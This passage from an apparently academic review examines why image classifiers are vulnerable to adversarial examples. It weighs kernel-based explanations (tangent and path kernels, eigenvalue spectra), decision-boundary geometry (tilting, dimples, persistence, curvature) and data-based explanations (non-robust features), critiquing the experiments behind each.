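where $p$ is a probability distribution over inputs. The Mercer eigenvalue $\mu_i$ belongs to the kernel and this distribution together. The Gram eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ belongs to the kernel and a particular list of $n$ training inputs. If those inputs are independent draws from $p$, then $\lambda_i/n$ approaches $\mu_i$ as $n$ grows. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) uses this kind of relation to estimate Mercer eigenvalues from a kernel matrix. With 10,000 training examples, a Gram eigenvalue of 10 corresponds to a Mercer eigenvalue of only about 0.001, so "near zero" means different things on the two scales.

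The kernel may differ as well. In a related paper, *Bayesian Treatment of the Spectrum of the Empirical Kernel* (2025), El Harzli and Cuenca Grau build a network's kernel from the outputs $h(x)$ of its last hidden layer:

$$K(x,z) = \frac1N\,h(x)\cdot h(z),$$

where $N$ is the width of the layer. This corresponds to the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the last layer's weights, apart from the scaling. The NTK also includes the gradients with respect to all the other parameters, so even on the same images the two kernels can have quite different spectra.

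The two accounts also describe different effects of an attack. For Tsilivis and Kempe, the architecture and training data fix the eigenvalues before anyone chooses a test image, and the perturbation changes the image's projections. El Harzli and Cuenca Grau describe an attack as moving the eigenvalues towards zero. But a Mercer eigenvalue changes only if the kernel or the input distribution changes. If the trained network and its kernel stay the same, the eigenvalues can move only because attacked inputs have replaced ordinary ones in the distribution. So the theorem does not prove that an attacker exploits the weak eigenvectors of the Gram matrix.

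El Harzli and Cuenca Grau tested their prediction with two attacks, DeepFool and Fast Adaptive Boundary, on fully connected and convolutional networks. In every case, the distribution of Mercer eigenvalues shifted towards zero. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, so the attacked inputs end up very close to it. A natural control would compute the eigenvalues for ordinary inputs equally close to the boundary. If these eigenvalues shifted in the same way, small eigenvalues would indicate closeness to the boundary and have little to do with adversarial perturbations in particular.

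El Harzli and Cuenca Grau see their result as support for Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial examples are extremely rare even though nearly every test input has one close by. This would help explain how a network can have a low test error and still be easy to attack. It explains less about why some networks are more robust than others, because the theorem applies to any network that fits its training data exactly and meets the other assumptions, and an adversarially trained network could do both. For the account to pass the contrast test, someone would have to show that the eigenvalues for robust networks stay away from zero within the perturbation budget.

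More recent evidence concerns a different spectrum, the frequencies in an image, which range from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (Basile, Karantzas and colleagues, 2025) compares the frequencies that matter most to a network's classification with those that attacks exploit, and finds a strong correlation. This fits the idea that a network's implicit bias determines where it is fragile. It is weaker evidence that fragility lies in the kernel's weak eigenvectors, because a function that varies slowly across the space of images can still depend on fine detail within each image. The correlation would also appear if attacks targeted whatever the network relies on, including strong directions.

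### Kernel machines built from trained networks

The attack by Tsilivis and Kempe works for networks that stay close to their initial kernel. A network that learns features ends training with a different kernel, which might predict its adversarial examples. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with surrogate kernel models, which are kernel machines fitted with a network's kernel to imitate the network.

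On ordinary images, the surrogates were about as accurate as the networks, but similar accuracy is weak evidence that they match individual predictions. Engel and colleagues fitted surrogates to the outputs of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With one approximation of the tangent kernel, the surrogate's test accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the network's. But the rank correlation between the two models' confidence in the correct class was only 0.44, so they put about 72% of image pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Another approximation raised the correlation to 0.67. Surrogates fitted to the true labels generally did better than those fitted to the network's outputs, and Engel and colleagues judged the method effective overall for tracing predictions to training data.

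For the adversarial test, Engel and colleagues used a much smaller problem with only two classes, the digits 1 and 7, which they chose because they look similar. The kernel machine's output at $x$ depends on the parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, so an attacker has to differentiate this gradient again, with respect to the input. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so the networks used sigmoid units, which are smooth. Each network had three fully connected layers of 100 units. After training each network, they extracted its NTK and fitted a support vector machine with it.

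Engel and colleagues then attacked both the networks and the support vector machines that used their kernels, with seven steps of projected gradient descent under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks, and the two models' performance changed differently as the budget grew. This held in several kinds of attack, including those that tested each model on adversarial examples made for the other or for independently trained models. Engel and colleagues reported it as a limitation of their method.

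The surrogates therefore failed the fidelity test on attacked inputs. This does not contradict the exact path kernel, which reproduces the network at every input but uses its whole training history, while a surrogate uses only the final kernel and new weights. Some weights on the tangent features would reproduce the network exactly, but the support vector machine finds the weights that separate the training examples by the widest margin in feature space, and these may give a different function away from the training data. The surrogate may then rely on tangent features that hardly affect the network's output, which would give an attacker extra directions to exploit. Engel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

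Engel and colleagues also read the experiments by Tsilivis and Kempe less favourably than Tsilivis and Kempe did. They took the fall in similarity between the kernel's and the network's gradients during training as a sign that the infinite-width NTK is a poor surrogate under attack. Both readings are defensible, because a similarity of 0.7 is high enough for the kernel's perturbations to fool the network but too low for the kernel to give accurate distances to the decision boundary or to predict exactly which images will withstand an attack.

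Some of the difference between the networks and the support vector machines could come from gradient masking. Sigmoid units have almost no gradient when their inputs are large, and a seven-step attack may not get past this. The attacks transferred from other models partly control for gradient masking. Engel and colleagues also let pixel values leave the valid range, so some attacked inputs were not proper images, though this applied to both models.

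The experiment is as small as the one by Tsilivis and Kempe, and its narrow networks limit it further. With only 100 units per layer, the kernel can change a lot during training, so there is little reason to expect a machine fitted to the final kernel to reproduce what the network learned along the way. The kernel changes less in wider networks, so a machine with the same loss function should match them more closely. Ten random seeds make it unlikely that the difference was an accident of one training run, but all ten networks had the same width, so the result does not show how wide a network must be before its kernel predicts its adversarial examples.

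## The view that fragility lies in the shape of the decision boundary

Kernel accounts are meant to explain adversarial examples by how a classifier compares inputs. Geometric accounts are meant to explain how the decision boundary can pass so close to nearly every image without causing errors on ordinary ones. Both can be right, because the output that determines the boundary also has a kernel form. A geometric account would then describe the boundary shape that the kernel has to produce.

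### Four pictures of the boundary

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the boundary near each image is almost flat, and they traced this to network design. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to work mostly where the sigmoid is nearly straight, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If this linear account is right, one straight step along the gradient should fool a network about as often as a long search.

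Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that high dimension and linearity are not enough to explain adversarial examples. They constructed classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They also noted that the perturbations that fool a logistic regression on 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool a deep network on photographs. In their account, the data lie on a thin sheet in the space of all images, and the decision boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the sheet.

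Suppose the two classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. The classifier $f = x_1$ has a boundary at distance 1 from each centre. The classifier $f = x_1 + 10x_2$ labels the data almost equally well, since the extra term is typically about 0.1, but its boundary is only $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.0995$ from each centre. For a linear kernel, this is equivalent to the weak-direction view, because the Gram eigenvalue for the second coordinate is about 10,000 times smaller than for the first, and the second classifier relies heavily on that coordinate.

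Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the tilt. With very strong regularisation, a linear classifier approaches one that assigns each input to the nearest class average, which minimises the problem. With very weak regularisation, it tilts to fit the last few training examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary.

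*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the observation that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, of far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. It proposes that training has two phases. In a fast clinging phase, the decision boundary moves until it nearly coincides with the image manifold. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary forms shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. On this account, an attacker only has to push an image a short way off the manifold and through the nearest dimple.

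This would explain why perturbations look like noise instead of the target class, since the nearest images that really belong to that class lie far away along the manifold. It would also explain why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Deeper dimples put the boundary farther from each image, but also make it turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes.

Bell conjectures that adversarial examples sit in sharp corners of the decision boundary, where a thin wedge of the wrong class extends towards the image. An attacker can find the wedge by following gradients, but random noise usually misses it.

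### Do attacks leave the image manifold?

Shamir and his co-authors tested the dimple model by measuring how much of each adversarial perturbation lies along the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code give directions along the manifold. They ran a PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ norm, then repeated it, confining every step to these directions. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used two classes each.

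| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of a random vector ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| The same ratio for adversarial perturbations | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| On-manifold attack distance ÷ unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to its on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |

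Adversarial perturbations point mostly off the manifold, but so does almost any vector, because the manifold has so few dimensions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors. On MNIST they were clearly less perpendicular than random vectors, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to digits being easy to classify with a linear function. So these figures give little support to the more specific claim that networks develop unusually steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold.

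The last two rows add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose $f$ is nearly linear over the length of the attack and the perturbation follows the gradient. If the whole perturbation is $R$ times as long as its on-manifold part, then an on-manifold attack needs $R$ times the distance, and the on-manifold part supplies $1/R^2$ of the effect, or 7%, 3% and 3% for the three data sets. The measurements are close to these values, so they mostly repeat the information in $R$. They are also equally consistent with a flat boundary and a dimpled one.

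The approximation of the manifold is also a problem. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an unrestricted attack needed to move the image only about 0.3. The experiment therefore measured directions on a surface about 26 times as far from the image as the decision boundary was.

Shamir and his co-authors looked for evidence of clinging by measuring the average distance from test images to the decision boundary as a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the two-phase model predicts. But it was small even before training, and it would also fall if the network's output became steeper faster than its margins grew, whatever the shape of the boundary.

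The dimples were clearest with artificial data, where the training points lay on a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The network had 4,000 ReLU units, with only the first layer trained, and was much like the networks that Tsilivis and Kempe compared with the NTK. Its boundary first moved close to the data and then curved back and forth around the two classes, as the model predicts.

A Gaussian kernel machine would behave differently on such data. If all the training points lie in a flat plane, moving an input a distance $h$ straight out of the plane multiplies every kernel value by the same factor, $e^{-h^2/2}$ at length scale 1. With $b=0$, the output shrinks but never changes sign, so the decision boundary is perpendicular to the plane and only movement along the plane can change the label.

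A fully connected network has no such protection. The gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the training input, so if the data lie in a plane through the origin, gradient descent changes these weights only within that plane. Without weight decay, their components perpendicular to the plane keep their random initial values and affect the output as soon as an attacker moves an input off the plane. The dimple account therefore points to a specific property of the kernel to examine, its response to movement away from the data. Real images do not lie in a flat plane, so this calculation does not guarantee that Gaussian machines are robust on photographs.

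### How much of image space each class fills

The dimple model implies that vast regions off the manifold contain images that a network labels as cats although they look nothing like cats. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of such regions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For a given class, they used samples to estimate the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. Their main measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially.

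For a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the inputs the network assigned to each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of a class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had classes of lower dimension, though even the most robust network's classes had far higher dimension than natural images. Salvatore and his co-authors conclude that a class fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it.

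The result passes a version of the contrast test, but the measurement is probably not independent of fragility. Each sample starts as uniform random noise, and gradient ascent changes it until the network is 90% confident. In a fragile network, a tiny change is enough, so the finished samples are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction. A robust network requires larger and more structured changes, which lower the estimated dimension. The correlation could arise simply because robust networks are harder to fool, even when the starting point is noise.

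Salvatore and colleagues also studied how distance depends on dimension in a toy model where each class is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The latter corresponds to a distance of about 7, which is four times the largest $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation with a budget of 8/255. High dimension therefore brings the classes closer in this model, but not close enough for typical attacks. It also doesn't distinguish between the four pictures, since even a linear classifier gives each of its two classes a region of full dimension.

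### Persistence and sharp corners

To look for corners, Bell needed a measure of the space around an image that did not depend only on the nearest point of the boundary. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and record how often the label survives. The $\gamma$-persistence of an image $x$ is the largest noise level up to which at least a share $\gamma$ of its random neighbours keep its class:

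$$\sigma^*_\gamma(x) = \max\big\{s : \Pr[C(x+\sigma z)=C(x)]\ge\gamma \text{ for all } \sigma<s\big\}, \qquad z\sim N(0,I),$$

where $C$ is the classifier. They mostly used $\gamma=0.7$, and found the value by bisection. Larger values of $\gamma$ gave similar results near boundaries but needed more samples.

If the decision boundary were flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it would affect the label. A point at distance $r$ would keep its label with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability equals 0.7 at $\sigma = 1.91\,r$, so points at equal distances on either side of the boundary would have the same persistence.

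This symmetry breaks at corners. Suppose the wrong class occupies only a corner where ten perpendicular faces meet, and an adversarial image sits inside it at distance $r$ from each face. With noise added, the image keeps its label only if it stays on the right side of all ten faces, which has probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)^{10}$, and its persistence falls to $0.55\,r$. A natural image outside the corner can be very persistent, because even very strong noise moves it into the corner with a probability of only about $2^{-10}$, or 0.1%.

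On MNIST, Bell and his co-authors attacked networks of several sizes with L-BFGS and averaged the results for each network over 300 natural and 300 adversarial images. The table shows a selection of these networks. The first three have a single layer, with the regularisation strength $\lambda$ in brackets. The convolutional networks differ in their number of channels.

| Network | Test accuracy | Mean change per pixel | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
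|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer ($\lambda=10^{-4}$) | 92.09% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer ($\lambda=10^{-2}$) | 90.77% | 0.178 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer ($\lambda=1$) | 86.89% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 97.31% | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 97.61% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.36% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 98.96% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
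| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the convolutional networks, adversarial images were far less persistent than natural ones. The difference was small in the networks with two hidden layers and reversed in the single-layer networks. Bell and colleagues attribute the reversal to the attack, which had to change images so much in the single-layer networks that they ended up in a more stable position than natural ones. The value of 12.22 should be read with caution, because noise of that strength completely obscures an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Persistence at that level mostly reflects how the network labels noise.

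The single-layer results also support Tanay and Griffin's account. Stronger regularisation more than doubled the change needed to make the network misclassify an input, from 0.123 to 0.278, but lowered accuracy by about five points. The account therefore holds for nearly linear classifiers, though Bietti and his co-authors found that limiting the spectral norms of a deep network did not by itself make the network robust.

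Bell and his co-authors attacked ImageNet images of goldfinches, targeting 28 other classes. In AlexNet, average persistence was 0.0155 for natural images and 0.0049 for adversarial ones. In VGG16, it was 0.0146 and 0.0011, respectively. They also followed VGG16 along the straight line from one goldfinch image to an adversarial version that the network labelled as an indigo bunting, another bird. Persistence dropped just where the line crossed the decision boundary. They took this as a sign of curvature that favours the natural class.

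The difference in average persistence alone cannot establish that the decision boundary has corners. Most attacks search for small perturbations, so an adversarial image tends to end up just past the boundary, while the natural image lies farther from it on the other side. The adversarial image would therefore have lower persistence even if the boundary were flat. Persistence along the path across the boundary is better evidence, but it would also drop to zero at the crossing if the boundary were flat. A better test would compare points at equal distances from the boundary on its two sides, but Bell and his co-authors do not report one.

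At the natural persistence of 0.65 in the network with two layers of 100 units, a typical noise vector has length $0.65\sqrt{784} = 18$, while the adversarial perturbation has length about 2.4. A flat boundary 2.4 away would give a persistence of 4.6, and even one at half that distance would give 2.3, so the boundary around natural digits is certainly not flat at this range. But a thin corner would raise the persistence above the value for a flat boundary, and the natural persistence is below it.

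Low persistence does not identify fragile networks either, because on the contrast test it ranks two kinds of network in the wrong order. The convolutional networks had the least persistent adversarial images, yet attacks on them needed slightly larger changes than attacks on the networks with two hidden layers.

Bell and his co-authors also measured the angle at which a straight path crosses the boundary. They found the crossing point by bisection, took 5,000 points very close to it, and used attacks to move each one onto the boundary. The direction in which these points varied least approximates the perpendicular to the boundary. Lines between two test images crossed the boundary obliquely, while lines from a test image to an adversarial one tended to be closer to perpendicular, though the paper gives only histograms of the angles.

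One suggestion is that oblique boundaries may be related to vulnerability. But the shortest path to any smooth boundary is perpendicular to it, so an efficient attack should cross at a steep angle whether the boundary is flat or curved. There is no reason to expect a line between two natural images to follow the perpendicular, and in hundreds of dimensions most directions run nearly parallel to any given flat surface. The angles are therefore consistent with a boundary that has corners, but a boundary without corners would produce much the same angles.

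One experiment by Bell and his co-authors did change the geometry. They projected MNIST onto a subspace with 28 components per class, so that they knew the data manifold exactly, and penalised the part of the input gradient that pointed off it. Both this penalty and adversarial training aligned the gradients more closely with the manifold than ordinary training did. But the penalty improved robustness only slightly, and the gain against PGD was too small for them to call the networks robust. Adversarial training helped much more. If off-manifold gradients were the main cause of fragility, as the tilted and dimpled pictures imply, penalising them should have improved robustness more.

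### Measuring and penalising curvature

Curvature gives more direct evidence on shape. According to Bell, Fawzi and colleagues found in 2018 that decision boundaries have highly curved parts where the curvature is mostly negative, so each class's region is far from convex. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared ResNet-18 classifiers before and after a few epochs of adversarial training. They measured the curvature of the loss by estimating the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A few eigenvalues were large in the original networks, and curvature fell sharply after the adversarial training.

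Curvature also showed in the attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The original network is not nearly linear over this distance. If it were, one step would work about as well as twenty, but 38% of the images withstood the single straight step and almost none withstood the attack that could change direction between steps. The linear account therefore explains many of the errors but not all. It fits the adversarially trained network much better, which counts against the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

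*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by counting the linear pieces of a network's output along a line. It found more pieces in the direction of the one-step attack than in a random direction, and presents this as a refutation of the linear account. That claim is too strong, because a function with many pieces can still be nearly straight if its slope hardly changes from one piece to the next.

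Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors also derived how curvature affects the distance to the boundary. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label. If the loss is quadratic near $x$, the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

$$\|r^*\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

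With $\|g\|=1$ and $c=1$, the distance is 1 if the loss is linear. With $\nu=4$, the lower bound on the distance is 0.5. The paper's upper bound depends on how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between the two was 0.43 in the original network, which would put the distance between 0.50 and 0.61. Curvature can therefore bring the boundary closer even when the slope at the image stays the same.

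To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, they trained networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 81.2%, slightly above the 79.4% of the adversarially trained network. For a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under PGD was 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. This experiment comes closer to passing the intervention test than any other on the shape of the boundary.

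However, the experiment changed the curvature of the loss, which is not the same as the curvature of the boundary. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has a flat boundary, yet the second-derivative matrix of its logistic loss is $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This loss curves only along its gradient, and penalising this curvature also shrinks $w$ and hence the slope. In the networks of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning raised the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature from 0.43 to 0.90, which is closer to the linear case. Some of the gain from the penalty could therefore come from smaller slopes relative to the margin rather than from straighter boundaries.

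A formal guarantee would at least rule out gradient masking. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines bounds for each layer into an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. It uses this bound to certify a safe radius around each image, and penalises the bound during training. As with the RKHS norm, a large upper bound does not show that a network is fragile.

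In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) measured distances between inputs by how much the network's output probabilities change, and designed a two-step attack that follows the curvature of the resulting space. On MNIST, it fooled the network more often than an earlier one-step attack at every perturbation budget. But a two-step attack has an advantage over a one-step attack in any curved landscape, and the curvature here comes from the network's output probabilities, not specifically from the decision boundary.

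Recent experiments suggest that less curvature is not always better. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained each network adversarially on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Across two architectures and three training methods, robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Standard softplus, at 0.25, is well below this range, and ReLU is above it because its corner is infinitely sharp. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had found that activations that bend gently reduce the loss of robustness late in adversarial training.

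Yu and colleagues explain the peak by a trade-off. Activations that bend too little limit what the network can represent, and activations that bend too much make the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. They ran each setting only once, and they measured curvature with respect to the weights, which does not show how the decision boundary changed. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured the curvature of a network's representations instead, and found that adversarial training reduces it strongly while training for robustness to small shifts of the image reduces it only slightly. These studies support a link between adversarial training and smoother functions more strongly than a link between fragility and corners or dimples.

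### Tracing the boundary back to the training data

None of the four pictures identifies the training examples that put the boundary where it is. The path-kernel formulas could do this, because they write the output as a sum over training examples, and the input gradient is then also such a sum. Using the formula behind the exact path kernel, before the loss derivative goes into the features, we get

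$$\nabla_x f(x;\theta_T) = \nabla_x f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{i=1}^n g_i(x),$$

$$g_i(x) = -\eta\sum_s \ell'_{i,s}\int_0^1 \nabla_x\Big[\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s(t))\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s)\Big]dt.$$

The vector $g_i(x)$ is the contribution of training example $i$ to the input gradient. The first term vanishes if the last layer starts at zero. Bell's dissertation gives a similar formula, though the printed version omits the loss derivative $\ell'_{i,s}$.

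The training point that most supports a prediction need not be the one that makes it easiest to overturn, because the slope can split among the training points quite differently from the output. In the Gaussian machine with training points at 0, 1 and 3, the prediction at $x=1.5$ depends mainly on the point at 1. But the three points contribute −0.242, −0.375 and −0.546 to the slope there, so the largest part comes from the point at 3, which has the opposite label.

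Bell proposes splitting the gradients of adversarial attacks in this way and comparing them with the typical variation in the training data. He expects the comparison to show that attacks exploit sharp corners, some of which exist because the training data do not fully constrain the boundary. The same split could test the other accounts. If the boundary is tilted, a few hard-to-fit examples should supply most of the gradient along directions of low variance. If it is dimpled, the off-manifold part of the gradient should come mainly from training images near the input.

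The formula needs smooth activation functions, because with ReLUs we cannot simply move the input derivative inside the integral. An example is $f(x;u)=\max(ux-0.5,\,0)$ with a training step that moves $u$ from 0 to 1. After the step, the slope at $x=1$ is 1. The parameter gradient is $x$ while the unit is on and 0 while it is off, and at $x=1$ the unit is on for the second half of the step. Differentiating inside the integral therefore gives a slope of only 0.5, because it leaves out the effect of a larger $x$ switching the unit on earlier.

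Bell computed a related quantity, the derivative of a prediction with respect to each training image. On MNIST, which has 784 input dimensions, 94 directions accounted for 95% of the derivative's variation. On CIFAR-10, 1,064 directions were needed. Two networks with different initial weights shared many of these directions, and he connects this overlap with the transfer of adversarial examples. But the derivative describes how a prediction would respond to a change in the training images, not to the change an attacker makes to the test image.

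Bell leaves the decomposition of adversarial gradients to future work. In his dissertation, he asks whether dimension and curvature are a primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, and acknowledges that the kernel chapters "do not directly address the core question". The exact path kernel provides a way to trace a fragile boundary to particular training examples, but he has not yet used it to explain an adversarial example.

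## The view that the cause lies in the data and not in the kernel form

Tracing a fragile boundary to particular training examples would show how a network became fragile, but not that the kernel form caused the fragility. There are two logical objections to the claim that it did, and several rival explanations based on the data, the number of input dimensions and the size of the model.

### Two objections and a reply

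The first objection, which also underlies the contrast test, is that gradient descent gives both fragile and adversarially trained networks a kernel form, and a property that two networks share cannot explain a difference between them. A defender of the kernel explanation could answer that the kernel form is a necessary background condition, as oxygen is for a house fire, even though oxygen does not explain why one house burned and the next did not.

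This answer fails because no classifier lacks a kernel form. Take any score $f$ and any input $x_1$ with $f(x_1)\neq 0$, and define $K(x,z)=f(x)f(z)$. This $K$ is symmetric, and it is positive semi-definite because $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jf(x_i)f(x_j)=\big(\sum_i c_if(x_i)\big)^2\ge0$. Then

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{f(x_1)}\,K(x,x_1),$$

which is a kernel machine with one training example and a constant weight. The same trick works for a decision tree or a rule that someone wrote by hand, robust or not. A path kernel is more informative, because it comes from the training history, but the information is in the particular kernel.

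The second objection is that exact formulas pass the fidelity test automatically. Agreement between two models supports an explanation only if they could have disagreed, and the exact path kernel could disagree with its network only through a numerical error or a bug. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog, the kernel machine makes the same mistake, but this agreement does not explain the mistake. Approximate kernels can be more informative because they can fail to match the network. The attack that Tsilivis and Kempe computed from the infinite-width kernel could have failed on real networks, and the surrogates that Engel and colleagues built did not match the networks they were meant to approximate.

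The reply to both objections is that the explanation lies in which kernel the network learned. This is reasonable, but anyone who gives this reply must name a property of the kernel that can be computed without first attacking the network. Otherwise the explanation could merely restate the network's behavior, as it would with the kernel $f(x)f(z)$, whose properties are all just properties of the network's outputs. The property must also pass the contrast and intervention tests. A starting point is Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that the tangent kernel changes differently in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

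The learned kernel depends on the architecture, the initial parameters, the training method and the data. A cause in the data could therefore act through the kernel, and the two explanations would then be compatible.

### Patterns that predict the label but do not survive an attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known data-based explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label on both training images and new ones, but that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses these non-robust features along with the robust ones.

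Suppose two classes are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Each coordinate alone predicts the class as well as the other. The table gives accuracy before and after an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| $x_2$ | 84.1% | 15.9% |
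| $x_1+10x_2$ | 92.1% | 49.7% |

The last classifier is the most accurate one possible for these data. It is also the tilted classifier from Tanay and Griffin's account. In that account, the second coordinate was noise and overfitting caused the tilt, but here more training data would not remove the tilt.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a general result for two Gaussian classes with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the attacker pays a penalty $C$ for the size of the perturbation, the attack raises the loss of the ordinary classifier by

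$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d.$$

For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. With two dimensions, a total variance of 2 and $C=2$, the increase is 6 if the variances are equal and 36.4 if they are 1.4 and 0.6. The classifier multiplies inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it divides by the variance in each direction, much as a kernel machine divides by the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix. So for linear classifiers, the data account and the weak-direction view describe the same thing.

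To test the account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. For each image, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They labelled the image with the target class, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They chose targets at random in one version and gave every image of a given class the same wrong target in the other.

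| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, robust features could account for a little of the accuracy, because the perturbation may shift them slightly towards the target. The fixed targets rule this out. If every cat is labelled "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will misclassify every ordinary cat image. A network that used only the visible content would therefore score close to 0%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. A score of 43.7% is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the correct labels of ordinary images.

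Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust patterns. They started from a randomly chosen image and changed it until it produced the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a given training image. They then gave the new image that training image's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

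This experiment comes close to passing the intervention test, since only the images changed and the training method stayed the same. But an adversarially trained network had selected which patterns to keep, so the images contained information that network had learned from attacks during its training. The experiment shows that data can make a network robust, but not that anyone could find such data without first training a robust network.

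The kernel view implies that machines whose kernels magnify small changes should learn more from the relabelled images. A small perturbation hardly changes the values of a very smooth kernel, so a machine with such a kernel would treat the images with fixed wrong targets much like ordinary photographs with swapped labels, and it would learn the swap. To do well on normal test images, a machine needs a kernel that is sensitive to the perturbations. One could test this prediction without attacking the new machines.

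Not every adversarial example fits the data account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Input dimension

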